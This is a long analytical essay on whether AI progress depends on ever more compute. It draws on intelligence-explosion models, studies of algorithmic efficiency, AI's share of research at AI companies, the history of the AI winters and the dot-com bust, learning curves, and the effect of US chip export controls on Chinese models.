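With σ at 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers achieve only twice as much. An explosion would then happen only if ideas became easier to find as methods improved. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that λ exceed β, and labour's share no longer matters.

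A σ slightly below 1 rules out acceleration that lasts forever, but research effort could still grow 16-fold before reaching the ceiling if σ is 0.8, and about 500-fold if σ is 0.9. If only a few steps remain, as Porter thinks, that much growth might be enough to complete them.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests compute and researchers are easy to substitute for each other. On this reading, σ is 2.58, which is easily high enough to allow an explosion.

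Their other version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. A good test of a new method may need a training run nearly as large as the company's largest. As the largest runs grow, each of these experiments costs more, even though the price of compute falls. By this measure, the cost of an experiment rose faster than the cost of a researcher, and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

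The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts include sales and office staff. The biggest weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments per company constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. However, they also note that if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed the answer completely.

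If investment halted and companies stopped building larger models, frontier experiments would stop needing more compute, and a company could run more of them by training a smaller model. It still couldn't multiply experiments the way it could multiply AI researchers. Better methods don't increase the number of frontier experiments it can run, because they make experiments and the frontier model more efficient by the same factor.

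### How much better methods owe to bigger computers

One well-known estimate is that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, which suggests that there is room for progress on existing chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by training small models with and without the period's main innovations. At small scale, the innovations they tested made training less than ten times more efficient, and the total stayed below 100 times even with generous allowances for those they couldn't test.

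Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more as computers get bigger. The most important was the change from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In small runs, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach the same performance, and about a 29th at a higher level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and several hundredfold at 2023 levels. The other large gain came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Together, these two changes account for 88% (on a logarithmic scale) of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

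So much of what forecasters call better methods was one old idea running on ever larger computers. A company with a fixed stock of chips would keep the gains it already had at its present scale, but it would get no more of this kind. It would also find new methods of this kind harder to recognise, since a method that works very well at large scale may look ordinary in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress too.

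They extrapolate a long way, from models with at most 29 million parameters to far larger ones, and their evidence stops at 2023, before reasoning models like o3. The past may also be a poor guide to what researchers would do without new chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the industry may have found methods suited to large scale because it expected ever more compute. Researchers or AI systems with a fixed supply would look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university labs already do.

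They illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of method quality and training compute itself. With 100 units of compute, capability can never exceed 10,000, even if the methods become a million times better. Searching for methods suited to small training runs would be a way around this ceiling, but nobody knows how much there is to find.

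Estimates of yearly efficiency gains vary widely, partly because of the disagreement about scale. Gundlach and colleagues get about 2.1-fold a year from their reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues cite threefold for initial training on text, and both 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Tadepalli cites an earlier version of Gundlach's work that puts the part of the gain that doesn't depend on scale at only about 9% a year.

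For the first months after it stopped buying chips, a company would keep only the part of its progress that comes from better methods. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, methods provide 41% of the growth in effective compute. If methods improve tenfold, they provide 59%, and if they improve by 9%, they provide 5%. Even that progress would slow over time as ideas got harder to find, unless AI took over enough of the research.

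### What AI adds to research in 2026

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities.

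According to Anthropic, AI's research judgement has also improved. In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

Automating a large share of the work doesn't necessarily speed it up by as much. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than people can check it. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

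Estimates differ on how much faster researchers would have to work to double that pace. Anthropic has estimated that it would take about ten times the productivity gain the company was observing. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research objects that this would mean about a 40-fold gain, and guesses that fivefold would be enough. The AI Futures Project's model implies about eightfold. If progress came entirely from research, and λ were 1, gains of 40-fold, fivefold and eightfold would put labour's share at 19%, 43% and 33% respectively. All three shares are well below the two thirds in the appendix by Whitfill and colleagues, and so less favourable to an explosion.

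Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop already sustains itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and multiply three numbers:

- the return to research, meaning how fast methods improve relative to the growth in research effort (about 1, since both have roughly tripled each year);
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, which nobody has measured directly;
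- the number of index points gained when the logarithm of effective compute rises by 1 (about 6.5, which means that ten times more effective compute adds about 15 points).

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1, which with these values requires each extra point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was close to nothing. Staff at Anthropic have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. To reach 15% per point, AI would have had to make them more than nine times as productive.

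The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. Technical workers in a METR survey reported a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2–4% per point. The staff reports also concerned Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, so the 16 points don't match the gain exactly.

Even so, the gap between 9% and the 15% threshold is not reassuring, because 9% is an average over more than a year and the benefit of each point seems to be rising. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is already above the threshold. The threshold would fall to about 7% if methods were improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough to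 speed up progress a lot. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *When AI Builds AI* that it may be difficult to detect an explosion or rule one out in advance.

Acceleration could also be confined to work that is easy to check, such as coding, mathematics and the tuning of training software. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could also be short, because a program that already gets half of what a chip can theoretically deliver can be made at most twice as fast. An explosion in these areas might therefore stop well short of superintelligence.

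### What research agents cost in compute

AI systems that do research need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. The share must have started at 1% or less, but OpenAI hasn't said what it is now. It could, for example, be 10%, which would leave most of the compute for experiments, or 50%, which would leave only half.

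A company that is still buying chips can run more AI research agents and more experiments at the same time. If its chip supply is frozen, every additional agent takes compute away from experiments, training or paying customers, unless the agents come to need less compute to run.

More agents may also add little after a point. In July 2026, METR measured how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but that their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' work cost about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed, but their returns fell much more slowly. This is one task, and better models may get further, but the result suggests that a company can't yet turn inference compute into discoveries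 at a steady rate.

In a paper from late October 2026, Tadepalli builds the same difficulty into a model of the whole process. He argues that the usual equations treat the quality and quantity of researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer-science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his model, AI can do only some research tasks, and people must do the rest. An explosion requires AI to take over new tasks quickly, and the computing power needed to run it must also fall quickly. If only the computing power falls, the tasks that still need people hold research back, and if AI only takes over new tasks, the same chips have to cover more and more work.

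His formula puts a ceiling on the benefit of partial automation, and automating the last tasks raises that ceiling far more than automating the first. Suppose Anthropic's 26% meant that AI could do that share of research tasks without people and at no cost. With Tadepalli's main estimate of how well research tasks can substitute for one another, research output would rise to at most 2.2 times its original level. If AI did 90% of the tasks, the ceiling would be more than 300 times that level.

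Tadepalli finds that AI is probably learning new tasks fast enough. It is about as likely as not that AI is also becoming cheaper fast enough, because efficiency has been growing only about 1.07 times as fast as research staff. When he varied all the uncertain inputs together, 49% of 200,000 simulations ended in an explosion, though he cautions that this figure is not a probability. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains ended in an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

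The model leaves out experimental compute, which makes the 49% look too high. If total research inputs have tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, efficiency has been growing only 0.84 times as fast as those inputs, which is below the threshold. But the model also leaves out full automation and AI with much better research judgement than any person, either of which could make an explosion more likely.

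### If investment stopped tomorrow

Suppose companies could maintain the chips they have but never add to them. As in the earlier worked example, the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, and the goal is a work month of 167 hours. Reaching it takes 13.5 months if nothing slows down. Without more chips, the whole gain must come from better methods. If a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by 0.45%, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, methods must become about 184 times more efficient, which is 7.5 doublings.

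The table shows how long this would take if the first doubling took six months and λ were 1. In the rows with AI researchers, AI can replace human researchers completely from the first day.

| Who does the research | λ/β = 0.95 | λ/β = 1.89 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 112 years | 17 years |
| AI, with labour's share at 35% | 30 years | 5.8 years |
| AI, with labour's share at two thirds | 10.6 years | 2.8 years |

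Even without an explosion, AI researchers shorten the wait from a century to between one and three decades. Losing investment still delays progress when there is an explosion. In the bottom right-hand corner, the work month arrives 20 months late because the company has lost its fivefold yearly growth in compute, and the acceleration needs years to make up for it. A horizon of ten work years would come after 59 months instead of 41. Both delays are longer than the one year that a threefold loss of compute would cause, though Porter could still call this a small change to the trajectory.

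These times depend heavily on the link between efficiency and horizon. If horizons have grown faster since 2024 because each unit of effective compute now counts for more, 4.4 doublings might be enough, and the 10.6 years would fall to 3.7. If σ is 0.5 and compute and labour have equal weight, AI researchers could at most double research effort, so the times in the top row would fall by no more than half. The assumption of complete replacement is also far from true today, since Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, under supervision. AI might be ready to take over if a halt came next year or the year after, but it would not be ready tomorrow.

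In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, AI improves itself without people and only compute limits the pace, according to The Decoder. That limit wouldn't rise unless someone added chips. A company could still buy some with its own revenue, which better models would increase. But Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment, so revenue alone would buy far fewer chips at first. Earning that revenue would also require them to use chips to serve customers instead of running research agents.

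### The view that one new idea could suffice

All of these calculations assume that superintelligence will come from today's kind of model, which needs huge amounts of compute. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends the older view that a small team will build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within weeks or months, using very little compute. He thinks language models will not become superintelligent because they get most of their power from imitating human writing, and imitation has inherent limits.

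His main evidence is the human brain. He believes the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout, and that the algorithm must be fairly simple because its design fits in the genome. The same design, unmodified, let people invent farming, science and computers. So a powerful learning algorithm exists, but nobody has written it down yet. He expects that once someone does, a single gaming graphics card, or something like it, could train a human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed.

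Several readers disputed that the brain's example means a discovery will come soon. One argued that people expect superintelligence soon only because language models have succeeded, and that if these models turn out to be a dead end, the field is back to waiting for a breakthrough that neuroscientists have sought for decades. Another pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer perform only about as well as it does, which suggests that most gains come from scale. A third answered that this might show only that all the alternatives share the same limitation.

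Another critic conceded that many more people can now afford to test new ideas using roughly as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. A training run of that size cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. The critic didn't think this argument alone justified putting the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%. Byrnes himself concedes that very profitable technologies rarely advance through sudden leaps that were possible years earlier, but he gives a few examples, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin.

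The results on scale count against part of Byrnes's view. The transformer's advantage was modest in small experiments and grew with compute, so if the next great method is similar, a team with a single graphics card might test it and discard it. But Byrnes predicts a different kind of method, one that already works well at small scale, and the transformer's history doesn't rule out such a method.

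If Byrnes is right, an end to investment would hardly affect when superintelligence arrives. He thinks progress towards AGI depends on researchers who work with toy models and publish their results freely, and a university could pay for that in a depression. A crash might even bring superintelligence sooner by pushing talented people out of language-model companies and into this research. A crash would matter more if, as one of his critics suggested, the new method has to build on language models or can only be found with their help, because those models would have to be good enough before the money ran out.

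## What the AI winters and the dot-com bust did to progress

AI has been through two severe funding cuts, known as AI winters. Researchers kept important ideas alive through both on very little money, much as Byrnes would expect, but some of those ideas became useful only decades later, when computers were fast enough. The dot-com bust that began in March 2000, by contrast, hurt private investors more than research groups, and it left behind a great deal of expensive equipment that other people could use.

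### The cuts of the 1970s

Britain's AI winter began with a quarrel among senior staff at the University of Edinburgh, then one of the few places in the world working on AI. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, recalls that their main sponsor, the Science Research Council, noticed the discord and asked the mathematician Sir James Lighthill to review the field. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had steered Lighthill's supposedly independent report.

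In his 1973 report, Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but he was scathing about work that tried to join the two, especially robotics. He also thought faster computers had done little for automated theorem proving, because the number of possible steps grew quickly enough to cancel out any gain in speed.

British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). By 1979, the University of Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff (Williams, Galanos and Yang, *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, 2024). Funding stayed scarce until 1983, when the government started the Alvey Programme in response to Japan's computing plans, and the department grew to 15.

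In the United States, most of the money for AI research came from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Amid anger over the Vietnam War, Congress told the military to fund only research with a direct military use. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) dates this rule to 1969. DARPA moved money out of robotics after the Lighthill report and its own review. It also ended a speech-recognition programme that had received $3 million a year for five years, and cancelled the planned five-year follow-on.

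The historian Thomas Haigh disputes that this was a winter at all. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, he dates the restriction on DARPA to 1973 and points out that the AI group of the main American computing society grew from 1,241 members that year to 3,500 in 1978. He suspects that the cuts hurt mainly a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs. The growth in membership makes it hard to believe that the field stood still, though it measures interest rather than spending and so doesn't rule out losses.

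### The end of the expert-systems boom

Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist by applying rules engineers had drawn from interviews. The computer maker DEC used one to configure its machines and claimed that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Startups sold the software and Lisp machines, expensive workstations built for the programming language AI researchers favoured. DARPA promised $1 billion over ten years, and federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

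In 1984 Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, described a worst case in which DARPA's vehicles failed to drive, every startup went under and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. Much of this came true. The Lisp machine industry collapsed after Sun Microsystems undercut it with ordinary workstations. Expert systems needed specialists to maintain them, and few companies could afford enough. Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems by 1989. DARPA gave up its flagship autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned towards numerical computing.

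Public funding fell less than the term "AI winter" suggests. DARPA's information-sciences budget, which covered some of its basic AI research, fell 37% between 1991 and 1996, from $35 million to $22 million a year. Commercial demand fell further, but the National Research Council still put the North American market for expert systems at about $250 million in the late 1990s. The loss of prestige lasted longer than the loss of money. Haigh describes a two-decade slump in which no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, between 1995 and 2010.

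Much AI work continued. American AI patents rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, partly because patent rules changed, and South Korean funding for AI kept growing. Even DARPA's failed vehicle programme had paid for research at Carnegie Mellon University that later self-driving projects built on.

It is hard to say how much the cuts delayed progress. In both winters, funders left after the technology had disappointed them, so progress slowed partly because the problems were hard. With more money, developers of expert systems might only have written more rules that nobody could maintain.

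### Ideas that waited for cheap computers

The clearest example of research continuing after its funding ended comes from DARPA's abandoned speech programme. James and Janet Baker, who worked on it as students, used statistics instead of rules of English to find the most likely sequence of words for a series of sounds. After finishing their doctorates in 1975, they took the method to IBM, then to a subsidiary of Exxon, and in 1982 to their own company, Dragon Systems. DARPA started funding them again in 1986.

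The Bakers' program at IBM recognized 1,000 words and took about an hour to decode one sentence. A spoken sentence lasts perhaps five seconds, so the program had to run about 720 times faster to keep up with a speaker. If computers double in speed every two years, that speedup takes 19 years. Dragon released its continuous dictation program for ordinary users in 1997. The close match between the estimate and the release date is partly luck, since the new program ran on desktop computers instead of a mainframe and recognized 23,000 words. Still, hardware seems to have held the Bakers back much more than DARPA's cut did.

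Researchers also kept working on neural networks when AI went out of fashion, under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". Geoffrey Hinton wrote his doctoral thesis at Edinburgh during the first winter. In 1986, he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the procedure that works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error so that training can adjust it. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a type of neural network, in 1997, during the second winter.

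Backpropagation and LSTMs came into wide use long after they were invented. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained with backpropagation, won a well-known contest after less than a week of training on two gaming graphics cards. Gamers had paid for most of the development of that hardware. In the years after 2012, Google adopted LSTMs for speech recognition and translation.

This history partly supports Porter. The decisive ideas cost little and came from small groups that a crash could not easily have stopped. The AI slump also did not slow progress in chips, because AI made up too little of chipmakers' sales to affect them.

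But backpropagation's breakthrough took 26 years, and more money could have brought it sooner. ASCI Red, a supercomputer that the US government bought in 1997 for about $50 million, had a little under half the theoretical speed of the two graphics cards that trained AlexNet. It could in principle have trained the network in about two weeks, 15 years early. Nobody would have offered a neural-network researcher that machine during an AI winter. Money alone wouldn't have been enough, since AlexNet also needed more than a million labelled photographs, most of which did not exist before the web grew. Still, a rich funder can buy computing power years before a poor one can afford it, and the advocates of delay believe investors are doing that today.

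### What the dot-com bust left behind

In the late 1990s investors invested heavily in unprofitable internet companies and in the telecoms companies that were to carry their traffic. The Nasdaq share index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not pass its old peak until 2015. American venture capital investment fell from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003. Many online shops closed, and the telecoms companies Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt.

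Internet use kept growing throughout the bust. WorldCom had encouraged the belief that traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean about 12-fold growth a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko showed that it was doubling about once a year, which was very fast but far too slow to fill the cables. Under 5% of American long-distance fibre was in use, according to estimates from the time, and new equipment was also raising the capacity of each strand.

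Bankruptcy made this capacity cheap. Global Crossing collapsed owing $12.4 billion, and a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. The new owners did not have to earn back the original cost, so they could charge much less. Exodus, a large web-hosting company, went bankrupt in 2001, and its data centres changed hands twice in the next three years. YouTube, Amazon's cloud business and Netflix's streaming service all started between 2005 and 2007, when moving data had become cheap.

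The bubble probably brought these services forward, but not by as much as the amount of idle fibre suggests. Most American homes with internet access still used dial-up in 2002, and laying cable between cities didn't make their telephone-line connections faster. Online video wasn't practical until homes had broadband, which required separate investment.

AI chips left over from a bust would be less useful to later users than the fibre left over from the dot-com bust. A fibre cable lasts for decades, and its owner can increase its capacity by changing the equipment at each end, whereas a chip can't be upgraded. If the computing power that a dollar buys rises 1.4-fold a year, then after five years new chips deliver 5.4 times as much for the same money, and the old ones may cost more in electricity than their work is worth. The buildings and grid connections would keep their value for longer.

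On the other hand, a research group could rent left-over AI chips the day the price fell, without waiting for local broadband or anything like it. The chips would therefore help most in the first year or two after a crash, while left-over fibre was still useful a decade later. If chip buying slumped for long, the left-over chips would stop being useful before the slump ended.

### Whether computing improves with time or with production

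The bust hit chipmakers too. Worldwide chip sales fell 32% in 2001, from $204 billion to $139 billion, and did not pass their 2000 level until 2004. Yet Intel introduced smaller transistors in 2001 and again in early 2004, much as it had planned.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and later books, the inventor Ray Kurzweil plots how much calculation $1,000 buys, from the mechanical calculators of 1900 through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to modern chips. The line climbs faster and faster, and he sees no effect on it from the world wars or the Great Depression. If he is right, economic shocks barely affect the price of computing.

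His chart is a weak test of that claim, though. It covers a century and so many orders of magnitude that a delay of two or three years would be almost invisible. The wars it covers also brought money into computing. The US Army commissioned ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer, in 1943, and during the 1950s IBM earned more from custom military systems than from its new lines of standard computers, according to Haigh. Steady progress during wars that funded computing is therefore little evidence of what would happen in a crash that stops people from buying computers.

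A rival view goes back to Theodore Wright, who noticed in 1936 that the cost of building an aeroplane fell as a factory built more of them. On this view, costs fall because of accumulated experience, so a fall in sales should slow progress. One equation covers both possibilities:

cost = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

Here c₀ is a constant, Z is the number of units produced so far, t is time, a is the rate at which cost falls with time alone, and b measures the effect of experience. In the pure form of Kurzweil's view b is zero, and in the pure form of Wright's a is zero.

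Ordinary sales figures rarely show whether progress depends on time or on cumulative production. When production grows at a steady rate, the logarithm of cumulative production rises in a straight line over time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress? (2017)* shows that laws based on either one then make similar predictions, and that production does grow quite smoothly in practice.

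Falling costs can also increase production, because lower prices increase sales. Suppose costs fall 10% a year for reasons unrelated to production, each 1% cut in price raises sales by 1%, and sales grow another 5% a year anyway. Production then grows about 15% a year. Anyone who compared costs with cumulative production would conclude that each doubling of experience cuts costs by 37%, even though experience has no effect.

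### War production as a natural experiment

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, avoided both problems by studying American weapons production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what the battlefield required, largely regardless of price, so low costs were not the main cause of high production. Orders also rose and fell abruptly. Ford, for example, began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut output sharply by the following spring. Working hours per car kept falling after the peak, roughly in line with the rise in the total number built.

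The researchers assembled three datasets, including records from Ford's archive and a formerly classified handbook of munitions costs. For each dataset, they estimated how much of the fall in cost came from a time trend common to all products and how much came from experience with each product.

| Data | Measure of cost | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|
| 152 monthly series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | Working hours per unit | 33% |
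| 523 military products | Cost per unit at an early and a late date | 60% |
| Branches of the War Department | Index of contract prices | 54% |

In the first row, working hours per unit fell by an average of 6.6% a month, and time accounted for 2.2 percentage points of that. Lafond and colleagues conclude that time and experience mattered about equally across all three sets.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. For the contract prices, the effect of experience disappears when each branch has its own time trend, although the margin of error is wide. The researchers also had to estimate how much of each product factories had made before the war, and other plausible estimates could raise the share due to time to about 70%. An earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle found that productivity stopped growing when the plant scaled down production, which neither experience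 alone nor time alone would explain, but this pattern did not hold across the larger data.

Applying the result to chips requires more caution. Wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, whereas chip companies cut costs by constantly changing theirs. Lafond and colleagues had no product-level figures for research spending, so the effect they attribute to experience may partly come from research that grew along with production. Their time trend reflects whatever made all weapons cheaper at once, including, in 1943, an enormous national investment in factories. A crash could therefore slow that part of the cost decline too.

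Even so, a rough calculation suggests why a fall in sales might have little effect on chip prices at first. Suppose chip output has been growing 40% a year for many years, and that time and experience each account for half of the fall in cost. If a crash then cuts output by a third, cumulative production still grows by 19% in the next year, and costs fall about three quarters as fast as before. A slowdown of that size would be hard to see on Kurzweil's chart, and Intel's schedule after 2001 isn't evidence against it.

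But Kurzweil's argument is about the price of computing, and AI companies also depend on how much of it they can buy. Cheaper chips account for only about a fifth of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale, and bigger budgets account for most of the rest. Even if prices followed his curve through a depression, AI companies would still lose most of the compute growth they had planned.

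### Small budgets and large ones

When MIT set up its AI project in 1957, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky asked for a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and agreed to help supervise six graduate students. A group that small can survive almost any recession, because if one sponsor leaves, another can take it on for the price of a few salaries, as IBM and Exxon did for the Bakers.

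A modern training run is harder to move to another budget. Federal spending on AI in 1988 was about $750 million in today's money. Four technology companies are spending $700 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026, more than 900 times as much, though not all of it is for AI. A crash could end the experiments that show whether an idea works at large scale, even if every researcher kept their salary.

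In earlier AI winters, chipmakers had other customers, who paid for the hardware that neural networks eventually needed. AI has since become the main market. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia earned about 88% of its revenue from data centres. Its gaming revenue, $11.4 billion, could no longer cover the $12.9 billion it spent on research and development.

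## What chip export controls did to AI in China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China. This is the closest thing to an experiment on whether progress needs chips, because Chinese developers lost much of their access to the hardware but kept their researchers and could still read published methods. They should have kept level with American companies if only technical advances mattered, and should by now be almost two years behind if every gain depended on a developer's own chips. Their best models have trailed American ones by roughly half a year, and the controls are only one of several reasons for the gap.

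### What each rule blocked

The first controls covered chipmaking equipment and the most powerful chips for training language models (Meinhardt, Nong et al., *Beyond DeepSeek*). ChatGPT came out a month later, so Chinese companies lost access to these chips just before they saw what they had to match. Nvidia could no longer sell them its A100 and H100, but it designed the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips and were allowed under the rules. The US government blocked those as well in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does arithmetic at about a seventh of the H100's speed but has plenty of fast memory, so it suits running finished models far better than training new ones. In December 2024 the government also restricted the high-bandwidth memory that Chinese companies need to make their own AI chips.

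Policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to much of the world. The Trump administration dropped it in May, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, which stopped sales, but in July it agreed to grant licences. Chinese officials soon started discouraging companies from buying the chip.

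In December 2025 President Trump offered China the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department stopped refusing such sales by default and began judging each application separately. The conditions listed in the Financial Express article *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* included a cap on shipments to China at half the number that went to American customers, and a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

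By May 2026 Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and had permission for about 879,000, according to congressional documents described in Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. Alibaba had wanted roughly 950,000 and got approval for 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The gap is evidence of a real shortage, even if some buyers inflated their requests. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, and the fictional company in *AI 2027* leads the world with the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s.

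Few of the approved chips arrived. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the Chinese government was also restricting imports, to make its technology companies use domestic chips. James reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

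Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them. Reuters reported that 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number looks too high, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each.

The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that gives these companies more than a set amount of computing power (about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*). They also need a licence for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, so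 the rule is too recent to have affected any of the models discussed below.

### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model to have a higher score outright, the lag was six months.

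Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but Chinese companies such as Alibaba keep some of their best models closed. Epoch AI compared Chinese and American models directly and found that the Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that time was American.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the best closed models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in that attack than Claude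 Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best model at hacking in its time, so seven months understates how far behind DeepSeek's model was on that test.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, compared models in five fields and found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own published results imply a gap of only two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a well-known public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private programming test that CAISI built, they scored 44% and 78%.

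| Models compared | Field | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American, since 2023 | General | 7 (range 4–14) |
| Open and closed, January–May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | General | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Open and closed, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* also finds that public benchmarks understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. The longer lags in the table are therefore probably more accurate.

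China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a different kind of figure, a performance gap of about 3%, the lowest on record. A gap in scores doesn't show how far behind a model is in time, because when the best models get nearly everything right on a test, a model many months behind may score only a few points lower.

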